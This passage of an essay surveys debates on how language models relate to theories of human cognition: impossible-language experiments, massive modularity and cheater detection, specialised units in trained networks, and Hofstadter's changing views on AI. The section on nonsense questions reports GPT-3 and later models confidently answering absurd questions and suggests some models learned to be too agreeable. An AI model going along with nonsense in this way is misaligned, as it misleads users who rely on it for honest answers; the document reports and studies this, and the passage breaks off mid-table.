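BabyLM's rules limit training words but not computing power, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. BabyLM therefore also tests how far extra computing power can make up for missing data, though most of its models are small. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new category that year for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

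### Giving a network a head start

A network might learn from less data if it began with a suitable bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer such a bias to a network from a symbolic program that Piantadosi had built with Yuan Yang.

The program defines artificial languages by combining a few operations, such as joining two strings, choosing between them or repeating one. For example, "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English speakers string phrases together in a similar way, as in "under the vase on the table in the library". Before it receives any examples, the program assigns a higher probability to languages with short definitions than to those with long ones, a starting preference called a prior.

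McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning, as Lake and Baroni did with coloured circles, but their version changes the network's starting weights. They drew an artificial language from the program, copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from that language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn the language better. After 25,000 rounds, a network with the resulting starting weights could quickly learn many such languages.

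On 56 test languages, the network needed about as few examples as the symbolic program. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many.

The benefit almost disappeared when both networks learned English from 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between when it predicts the next one. It was 19.66 with the head start and 19.75 without. The network with the head start also did slightly better on four sets of sentence pairs, most clearly on sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". McCoy and Griffiths argue that a bias matters most when data are scarce, and the head start did help more in many of their tests with less text or smaller networks.

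Even the results on artificial languages are in dispute. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, found that the network did well only because its training on each language stopped after a few passes. With more passes, its predictions for new strings got worse, as if it were memorizing the examples. The original test also covered only each language's 25 most common strings, many of which the network had already seen.

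In one of the languages, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. The symbolic program learned this rule exactly. After training on 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 A's, the network could correctly predict where a string should end for up to 38 A's. Training on 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. The network generalized well past its training but did not learn to count without limit, much like the adding network that handled 100 digits.

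*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) also concludes that networks trained this way do not acquire a preference for simplicity. The starting weights clearly help, but they may not contain the bias McCoy and Griffiths meant to transfer.

A complete success would have partly supported Chomsky, since it would have shown that a learner with the right bias needs far less data. It would have left open whether the bias must be about language, because joining, choosing and repeating are just as useful for describing music or a sequence of movements. McCoy and Griffiths also do not suggest that people acquire their biases through this kind of training.

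### Impossible languages

Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull raised a different objection in The New York Times in 2023, that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". No known human language forms questions by reversing the whole sentence, or marks a verb's tense exactly four words after the verb. If children are biased against such rules but models learn them as easily as the rules of real languages, then models do not learn language as children do, even if they produce good English.

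The claim was testable, and Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested it. They altered English text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version, five times each:

- **Shuffled:** the words appear in a new order, either random or fixed by the length of the sentence.
- **Reversed:** all or part of the sentence runs backwards.
- **Late markers:** a sign showing whether the verb is singular or plural comes four words, or four word pieces, after the verb.

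Randomly shuffled English was the hardest to learn, followed by English shuffled in a fixed way. Ordinary English was easier than every shuffled version. The other differences were much smaller, though networks learned to predict the verb marker sooner and more confidently when it came directly after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues suggested that the networks learn a language more easily when related words are close together. People may share this bias, because they too process words one after another. If so, a bias that is not specific to grammar could explain part of the difference between possible and impossible languages.

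*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes this reading. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, so the networks' difficulty with it is not evidence of human-like biases. They learned several of the other impossible languages almost as well as English. Reversal is a fairer test. It neither adds nor removes information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on reversed and ordinary English, and any difference must come from the learner.

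Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six kinds of alteration. GPT-2 networks learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In seven of the nine languages, the real version was no easier for them to learn than the fully reversed one. Each comparison appears to rest on a single training run, and the researchers split text into pieces differently from Kallini and colleagues. But if such details can reverse the result, the finding that these networks learn real languages more easily is not very robust.

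Other results are mixed. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that ease of learning does not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 learned English much better than a reversed version, but this result, too, comes from only one run of each.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models. The table shows how much higher a model's perplexity was on altered English than on a matching unaltered version.

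| Model | Fixed shuffle | Marker four words late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | 58.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 36.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 17.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, as Chomsky predicted. Size does not fully explain this result, because the smaller Qwen model had a narrower gap between ordinary and impossible languages than a Llama model six times as large. The larger models had also learned ordinary language before the experiment. A model that already knows English can treat a scrambled version as a code to decipher, which differs from learning it as a first language.

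The evidence about human learners is uncertain too. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language. Adults can take part in experiments, but they already know a real language. So linguists mostly look for rules that no known language has and infer that children cannot learn them. But a rule might be missing because it makes speech hard to produce or understand, even if a child could learn it.

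## Does a mind have to be made of evolved special-purpose parts?

Chomsky's universal grammar would be innate machinery for a single job. In the late 1980s the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby began to argue that much of the mind is similarly specialised. In their view, evolution gave people separate mechanisms for choosing mates, avoiding predators, exchanging favours and many other problems their ancestors faced. A module is a part of a mind specialised for one kind of problem or information. The claim that all or most of the mind consists of modules became known as massive modularity.

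If any possible mind has to be made of special-purpose parts, a single learning program can't become broadly intelligent, however fast it runs. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argued that if general methods of reasoning were enough for intelligence, computers running those methods at enormous speed should have become intelligent, and that this had not happened.

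Language models have since learned a wide range of skills without evolved modules, so a machine does not need such modules. But several studies suggest that these models develop specialised parts during training.

### Two meanings of "module"

Fodor made the term popular in 1983 with a list of nine typical features, including speed and automatic operation. The most important was encapsulation, which means a module can't use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you measure them. Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense but general reasoning was not.

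Supporters of massive modularity usually meant something looser by "module" than Fodor did. In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) argue that the supporters' main idea was functional specialisation, and that critics who attacked Fodor's list had missed it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber used the word this way, as did Pinker in *How the Mind Works* (1997), which described the mind as a set of "organs of computation". Pinker thought a module might sprawl across the brain rather than occupy a neat patch of tissue. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, also a supporter, thought research should settle what a module is, and treated evolutionary psychology as a research programme rather than a finished theory.

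### Three arguments against a general learner

In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), Cosmides and Tooby argued that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. They accepted that people may have some general mechanisms, but only alongside many specialised ones.

One argument for special-purpose parts is that no single standard of success covers all problems. A learner needs to know when it has made a mistake, and what counts as a mistake varies from problem to problem. For example, having sex with a sibling and refusing to help one are both evolutionary mistakes. A general learner that discovered the first and concluded that it should avoid its relatives would then fail to help them.

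Another argument is that some useful facts can't be learned in one lifetime. A fatal snakebite, for example, comes too late to teach the victim to avoid snakes. Cosmides and Tooby's more elaborate example is helping relatives. Suppose a woman could help her brother have three more children, but would have two fewer herself. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so natural selection favours helping only if the cost is less than half the benefit. Here the cost is two children and half the benefit is one and a half, so selection favours refusing. Their mother is equally related to both, so selection favours her encouraging the help, which would give her three more grandchildren through her son and two fewer through her daughter. The woman can't observe the right threshold, and her family has an interest in teaching her the wrong one.

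The last argument is that unguided search takes too long. With ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰ plans of ten steps and 10²⁰ plans of twenty. A machine that checks a million plans per second would need less than three hours for the ten-step plans but about three million years for the twenty-step ones. A machine a thousand times faster could check plans only three steps longer in the same time. But if the original machine could rule out all but the two options worth considering at each step, it would have only 2²⁰, or about a million, twenty-step plans to check, and would finish in about a second.

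These are good reasons for an animal to have some innate guidance, but they are much weaker for a language model. Training gives the model one measure of error, how badly it predicts text, and the text covers siblings, snakes and everything else people write about. The text also includes what millions of people found out, so the model isn't limited to one lifetime's experience. The search argument shows that a mind must ignore most of its options, but the mind can learn which ones to ignore.

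Cosmides and Tooby's own account of evolution also shows that a general process can produce specialised abilities. Natural selection has a single criterion, reproduction, and no built-in information about snakes or siblings. Over thousands of generations, variations that help organisms reproduce become more common. Training might produce specialised abilities in a network in a similar way.

### Catching cheaters

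The best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning module comes from a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other"? The answer is A and 5, because only an A paired with a number other than 2 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 2, or just A.

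Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 24 and one is 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before.

Cosmides explained the difference by proposing that people have a module for detecting cheaters, those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. She argued that cooperation could not have evolved if people had been unable to spot cheaters. According to Cosmides and colleagues, 5–30% of people solve the puzzle when the rule describes something, but 65–80% solve it when breaking the rule means cheating. They report that people do just as well with strange rules, such as one that lets only men with tattooed faces eat cassava root. They also report the same pattern in every culture tested, including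 the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon.

People also look for cheaters when doing so gives the logically wrong answer. If the rule is reversed to say that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root, the logically correct choices are the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. But people tend to check the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo.

A rival explanation is that people are good at reasoning about any rule that says what someone may or must do. Fodor held a version of this view. To test it, Cosmides and colleagues told students that members of a tribe had to wear a piece of red rock around their ankle during a certain activity, and varied the activity. When it was going out at night, which students enjoy, 80% chose the right cards, compared with 52% when it was staying at home and 44% when it was taking out the garbage.

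In another experiment, the rule was that only pupils living in a certain town could attend its excellent school. Each version of the story gave a different reason why the people handling the applications might have broken this rule. When they were mothers who might be cheating for their own children, 68% of participants answered correctly. This fell to 45% when they were saboteurs and 27% when they were absent-minded volunteers.

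These results suggest that benefits and intentions matter, but each version had only 25 to 34 participants. The 52% for staying at home is also well above the usual rate for descriptive rules, so a rule about what is allowed may help even when nobody gains by breaking it.

Cosmides and colleagues think that a separate module handles rules about danger, such as wearing a gas mask when working with toxic gas. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) reports that R.M., a patient with brain damage, did about as well as other people on rules about precautions but scored 31 percentage points lower on rules about social exchange. This supports their view because the difference is hard to explain if one mechanism handles both kinds of rule, but the evidence comes from a single patient.

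In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) objected that the puzzle doesn't test reasoning. They argued that people choose the cards that seem relevant as soon as they understand the question, and that a story can make the right ones stand out. In one version, the prince of an imaginary country boasted that everyone of working age had a job. The rule was descriptive and nobody was cheating, but 70% of participants checked the right cards, because the boast brought unemployed people to mind. When the prince instead said that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% did.

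They also cite an experiment that used the rule that travellers to East Africa must be vaccinated against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% of people made the usual correct choice, compared with 15% when they learned that it had been abolished and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway. Sperber believed in massive modularity but thought that the card puzzle was the wrong evidence for it.

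Language models, like people, do better with rules about what people must do than with descriptive rules. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 80 puzzles of each kind. Every model did better on the first kind, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and the instructions. The models have no evolved cheater detector, so the same advantage in people is not, by itself, evidence that people have one. But the models may have learned the advantage from text written by people who do have one, and the study did not separate cheating from other ways of breaking a rule.

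Cosmides and Tooby (2015) concluded from their research that if people have a special mechanism for social exchange, their general intelligence must be relatively weak, because a powerful one would not need such a mechanism. But a specialised mechanism could also be useful because it is faster or works at an earlier age. The argument applies only to people, so it puts no limit on how powerful a general learner could be in a machine.

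### Fodor's reply to Pinker

Fodor answered Pinker's *How the Mind Works* with *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). His main objection was that modules can't explain reasoning that may draw on anything a person knows. Someone who smells smoke might think of the oven, a neighbour's barbecue or a news report about a forest fire, but an encapsulated module can use only its own information. People also prefer explanations that are simple and fit the rest of their beliefs, and judging simplicity and fit seems to require looking at those beliefs as a whole.

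Fodor also asked how a module receives the right problems. A cheater detector should switch on only when someone has agreed to an exchange, but recognizing an exchange is hard. Whatever recognizes it must deal with a wider range of situations than the detector does. If another module does the recognizing, that module also needs something to send it the right problems.

Fodor was still not optimistic about a general learning program. He thought nobody knew how a computer could do such open-ended reasoning, and he did not expect neural networks to solve the problem. Pinker replied in 2005 that Fodor had set the standard too high by modelling everyday thought on science, in which whole communities work on a problem for years.

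The looser definition of a module avoids part of Fodor's objection, since a specialised mechanism need not be encapsulated, but it makes massive modularity harder to test. Critics complained that evolutionary psychologists had retreated to a banal claim that was true of everything. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the whole debate rests on confusing levels of analysis. Fodor's encapsulation concerns what a person can know or control, as when you can't make an illusion go away, whereas evolutionary psychologists were describing the mechanisms that produce thought. At that level, everything the mind does comes from some mechanism with some function, so it makes no sense to ask whether part of the mind isn't made of mechanisms.

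If they are right, massive modularity in the loose sense implies almost nothing about AI, because a program that learns from any kind of data is also a mechanism with a function. A useful prediction has to specify how narrow the mechanisms are and whether they must exist before learning.

### "Better and better gadgets"

Pinker made such a prediction in the 2022 debate on Aaronson's blog, where he called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. For example, a good strategy for winning a basketball game is a bad one for losing on purpose. He therefore expected no "wonder algorithm", "just better and better gadgets", and saw no reason why the best self-driving system should also be a good babysitter.

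Pinker was right that no system can be good at everything, but forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil predicted only machines with roughly the range of human abilities. His prediction about gadgets has held up less well. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show off what it could do. Language models now do both routinely, and a single model can also write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation about either. Developers did not have to design a separate mechanism for each skill.

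Some AI systems are still specialised, including those in self-driving cars and AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein shapes. But a system that can do most kinds of office work is close to what people usually mean by general intelligence, even if nobody has a precise definition.

Pinker could still reply that one model contains many gadgets. To find out, researchers have looked for specialised parts inside the networks.

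### Specialised parts in trained networks

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of nonsense words. In a 2025 study, Badr AlKhamissi and three colleagues applied this method to language models. They found units that responded more strongly to sentences, and when they disabled those units, the models did much worse on language tasks.

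The method worked less well for other abilities. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for units involved in mathematics and in understanding other people's beliefs. Disabling the most active 1% did no more damage than disabling random units, which suggests that a unit can be active during a task without contributing to the answer. Disabling the "mathematics" units even hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than disabling the "belief" units did.

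In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) measured how much each unit in a model affects its answer. They gave the model two nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how far swapping each unit's activity between the problems would push the model towards the other answer. They repeated this for 46 tasks in six models and compared the most influential 0.1% of units for each task.

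Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these units on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks of different kinds. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's units and measured how many percentage points the model's accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Units' kind of task | Fall on other tasks of that kind | Fall on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
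| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The four kinds of task correspond to four networks in the human brain. Nobody had built these divisions into the models, and the units for the three kinds of reasoning were mixed together in the same layers, much as in Pinker's roadkill comparison. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. Since GPT-2 could still tell words about people from words about objects, the divisions in the other models seem to reflect more than differences in vocabulary.

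Han and colleagues think specialisation prevents interference. If the same units handled grammar and arithmetic, getting better at one could make the model worse at the other. Cosmides and Tooby had expected modules for a similar reason, arguing that a mechanism serving two different purposes has to compromise. The new evidence supports their view that specialised parts are useful, but in this case a general training process produced those parts.

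The divisions are not sharp, since even tasks of the same kind shared less than half of their top units. The results can also depend on how researchers choose the units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for Chinese and English units in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units clearly hurt English more in only five. Ranking the units differently reversed this asymmetry.

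### Networks with built-in divisions

Many recent language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the model is idle at any moment. The designers don't decide what each expert will do, so training could produce one expert for law and another for biology.

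In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in three models. They listed the experts each model used most for exam questions in each of nine subject areas, then compared the lists. For any two subjects, about 87% of the experts on either list were on both. A small group of experts handled most of the processing whatever the subject, while less heavily used experts dealt with specialised knowledge.

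*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that experts do specialise, but in tasks much narrower than law or biology. One such task was closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

The division by subject is clearer among the individual units inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the most important 6.25% of units for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these units, while samples on different subjects shared 15–24%. Chance would give about 6%. A subject's units tended to cluster in certain experts, which also received more text on that subject, but those experts processed text on other subjects too. This explains how the router can send more of a subject's text to certain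 experts even though few experts specialize in one subject.

These specialised parts can share information, unlike Fodor's modules, which were encapsulated. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a shared set of numbers that all later layers can use, and attention can bring in information from anywhere in the input. A unit that matters mainly for physical reasoning can therefore influence the model's inferences about a person's motives, and those inferences can influence the unit. This allows the kind of open-ended reasoning that Fodor thought modules could not explain, although researchers still don't know in detail how a model picks out relevant facts.

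## Does thinking depend on fluid concepts and analogy, as Hofstadter argued?

People who call a new political scandal "another Watergate" have noticed a likeness that no fixed list of features defines, since the new scandal may involve no burglary, tapes or president. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), argued that making analogies like this is the core of thinking. Analogy-making is also an example of the open-ended reasoning that Fodor thought modules could not explain.

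Hofstadter thought machines lacked fluid concepts, which overlap and change with the situation, and could not perceive themselves. Unlike Pinker and Marcus, he put little weight on innate modules or explicit rules.

Language models have since done many things Hofstadter expected only from a machine with a mind much like a person's, and in 2023 he said his core beliefs were collapsing. He may still be right that thinking depends on fluid concepts, because a network might learn them from text. But he was wrong to expect fluid behaviour in machines to be hundreds of years away.

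### How Copycat solves a puzzle

In the 1980s Hofstadter and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that makes analogies between short strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, it has to work out what ijk changes to. Most people say ijl, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer ijd also fits, if the change was "replace the last letter with d", but it seems literal.

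The problem gets harder when the second string is xyz. Nothing comes after z, and Hofstadter and Mitchell gave the program no way to go from z back to a.

Copycat has a network of permanent concepts, such as "successor", "predecessor", "first", "last", "leftmost", "rightmost" and "opposite". A concept becomes active when the program finds an example of it, and passes some of its activity to related concepts. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can replace the other. When "opposite" is active, the links between opposites get shorter.

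The program runs small processes called codelets. One might detect that b follows a, another might match the c in abc with the z in xyz, and a third might break up something that earlier codelets built. No central plan directs them. The program picks codelets at random, one at a time, but urgent ones are more likely to be picked.

A number called the temperature measures how incoherent the program's current interpretation is. At a high temperature, the program chooses almost at random and so explores many possibilities. As the interpretation improves, the temperature falls and the program increasingly favors the most promising options.

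A typical run on xyz begins by matching a with x, b with y and c with z, and finds the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". The rule fails because z has no successor. The temperature then rises sharply, and codelets start to break up the interpretation.

The trouble with z has meanwhile activated the concept "last", which is linked to "first". If a codelet identifies a as the first letter of the alphabet and z as the last, it may match a with z, which activates "opposite". That makes it easier for "rightmost" to turn into "leftmost" and "successor" into "predecessor". The rule then becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

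Many people find the answer wyz elegant, but few think of it at once. Copycat usually missed it too, most often answering xyd. But the runs that produced wyz ended at a lower temperature, so wyz was the better answer by the program's measure.

Copycat does use symbols and rules, but unlike the systems Marcus had in mind, it derives its rules from an interpretation of the problem that can change. However, Hofstadter and Mitchell had to supply the concepts by hand, and the program could only work with letters. It showed how concepts might adapt to a situation, but not how a mind could acquire thousands of them.

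### Debating the hardware forecasters

In 1999 Moravec and Kurzweil each published a book predicting that computers would surpass people intellectually and spiritually in the coming century, as the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* recounts. Hofstadter found the idea disturbing enough to organize public debates about it. The best known took place at Stanford on 1 April 2000, with both men on the panel.

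An eyewitness report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, put the audience at 700 to 800. Hofstadter had deliberately invited speakers who thought machine minds were possible, so they mostly discussed the consequences. He asked who "we" would be in 2093 or 2493, and whether machines might replace us. Moravec repeated his view that progress depends mainly on faster computers. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about machines that reproduce themselves. Kurzweil made fun of Joy but conceded near the end that some caution was probably wise. Hofstadter said afterwards that he had heard nothing new of the kind he was hoping for.

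In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, Hofstadter called the two men's books "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas" that was very hard to separate. He found this especially confusing because the men were not stupid.

*Hofstadter on AI*, a post on the blog Rough Type, quotes another interview from about this time, in which Hofstadter said he was "very glad" that AI still had a long way to go. If it had come close to human intelligence within a few decades, he would have feared that "our minds and souls were not deep". He regarded Kurzweil's optimism about machines as a deeply pessimistic view of people. Hofstadter's wish for the mind to be deep is not evidence that it is. The inflexibility of existing programs, including his own students' models, was better evidence.

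### Chess, music and translation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no program that played only chess would ever beat every human player. He thought any program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might not always want to play.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Hofstadter concluded that chess, like calculation, was more mechanical than people had realized. He still did not expect an architecture far simpler than the brain's to produce full human intelligence.

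Music troubled Hofstadter more. In 1979 he had written that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world and know joy and grief. The composer David Cope then wrote a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, that broke a composer's scores into pieces and recombined them in the same style. At the Eastman School of Music, Hofstadter had a pianist play one of the program's mazurkas and a little-known one by Chopin, and many of the music faculty thought the program's piece was the real Chopin. This showed that imitating Chopin's style takes far less than Hofstadter had thought, but not that a machine could have invented the style, since the program worked from Chopin's own scores.

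In 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that he was "terrified" and that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He feared that simple methods might be enough to produce what he valued most in people. Mitchell, who was there, describes the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

In public, Hofstadter kept criticizing the machines. In The Atlantic in 2018, he tested Google Translate on a description of a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French uses the same word, "sa", for "his" and "her" before "voiture" (car), so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. A translator who pictures the couple can add "à lui" and "à elle" to show whose car is whose. He concluded that the program was processing text without understanding it.

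### Asking GPT-3 about nonsense

In 2022 Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put absurd questions to GPT-3. Hofstadter reported the results in an Economist article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017.

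Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that it had no concepts, just a huge amount of absorbed text. But GPT-3 may have been bluffing, as a student might when an exam question makes no sense. The post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation by telling GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected many such questions.

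A comment under the post explains why this is a much easier test. Suppose GPT-3 initially assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a question being nonsense. Raising that to 80% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000. If the instruction raises the starting probability to one in three, evidence that multiplies the odds by eight is enough. GPT-3 might find that evidence in an unusual combination of words, such as "transport" and "Egypt", without much understanding.

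GPT-3 also rejected a sensible question in one commenter's test, replying "yo be real" when asked about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. The computer scientist Ernest Davis got mixed results. GPT-3 rejected his question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license.

Hofstadter's own examples soon became outdated. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, handled all of the questions without any special instruction.

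Models' general tendency to accept nonsense lasted longer. BullshitBench, a newer test, contains 100 other nonsense questions. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. In May 2026 the test's own page, *BullshitBench v2*, showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly objecting to 34 of the questions and partly challenging 39.

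Arena, a website that compares AI models, found that longer reasoning made most companies' models worse at spotting nonsense. It concluded that this ability comes from specific training, not from model size or reasoning. If so, a model that goes along with nonsense may have learned to be too agreeable, and its failure to object is weak evidence that it lacks concepts.

### The change of mind

Hofstadter's public view changed in 2023. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said he had thought of AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and had expected this to take hundreds of years. He said his beliefs were now collapsing, and he feared that machines would soon leave humanity "in the dust".

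Hofstadter was "completely surprised" that signals in language models travel in only one direction, because he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. It made him suspect that the human mind is less mysterious and complex than he had imagined.

The description is accurate for a single step. To choose the next piece of text, a transformer passes numbers through a fixed series of layers and never sends them back. But it then adds the chosen piece to its input and runs again, so a long answer takes thousands of runs, each affected by the text from earlier runs. A person who writes down a thought and rereads it does something similar. The network's success therefore shows that deep thinking doesn't need loops among the units, but not that thinking can do without loops altogether.

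Hofstadter remained critical of these systems. Days after the interview appeared, he published an essay in The Atlantic about a text in which GPT-4 had posed as him and explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". He could consistently believe both that the systems were becoming dangerously intelligent and that people should do their own thinking.

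Hofstadter reversed his view of what AI systems were doing. In 2022 he thought machine consciousness was at least decades away. A year later he told the columnist David Brooks that AI was doing the kind of thinking he cared about, such as recognizing an episode as a case of sour grapes. He believed that any system that thinks must have some degree of consciousness.

In June 2025, Horgan asked Hofstadter whether he took the singularity seriously (*Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, 2025). Hofstadter called it "very possible" and said he was very frightened. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", and a few years later he had changed the year to 2093. He now wondered whether to change it to 2033.

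### Strange loops

The other half of Hofstadter's theory concerns self-reference. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to represent mathematical formulas by numbers. A formula about numbers could then also be about formulas, and he constructed one that in effect meant "This formula cannot be proved". Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed their system of logic to prevent self-reference, but Gödel's method reintroduced it. Hofstadter thought a self arises in a similar way, when a brain made of lifeless molecules comes to represent itself. He called such a structure a strange loop.

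In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) argued that language models had refuted the idea that intelligence depends on self-reference. He wrote that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in self-reference to achieve this. Models can talk about themselves, he argued, because they can talk about almost anything. In his view, the theory that proved right was that intelligence is prediction, and that good prediction requires finding short descriptions of the data.

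Aaronson acknowledged a possible reply, that strange loops emerge in language models without anyone designing them. Gödel's example supports this reply, since self-reference appeared in a system whose designers had tried to exclude it. But the reply also weakens Hofstadter's case against the forecasters. If self-reference arises in any sufficiently general system, engineers don't have to discover how to add it, so the need for self-reference is no reason to expect a delay.

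### Letter strings as a test of language models

Researchers later used Copycat's puzzles to test whether language models can make analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students a new set of these puzzles. Some added complications, such as doubling the letters or reversing their order. Others moved from letters to words, such as "If abc becomes abd, what does 'cold cool warm' become?"

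GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%. The kinds of problem that the students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too, with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 also beat 40 students on number grids modelled on a standard intelligence test.

GPT-3's training text might have included many similar strings, so critics changed the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, found that GPT-3 did worse when the letters came in an unfamiliar order. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran larger tests. They rearranged two to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and included the new order with each problem.

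On problems with no added twist, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. With three added twists, accuracy fell to 26% for people, 20% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-3.

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the number grids. In a simple grid, the rows might be 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank. They either replaced the digits with symbols or put the blank in a random place. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

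| | Original grids | Symbols for digits | Blank in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
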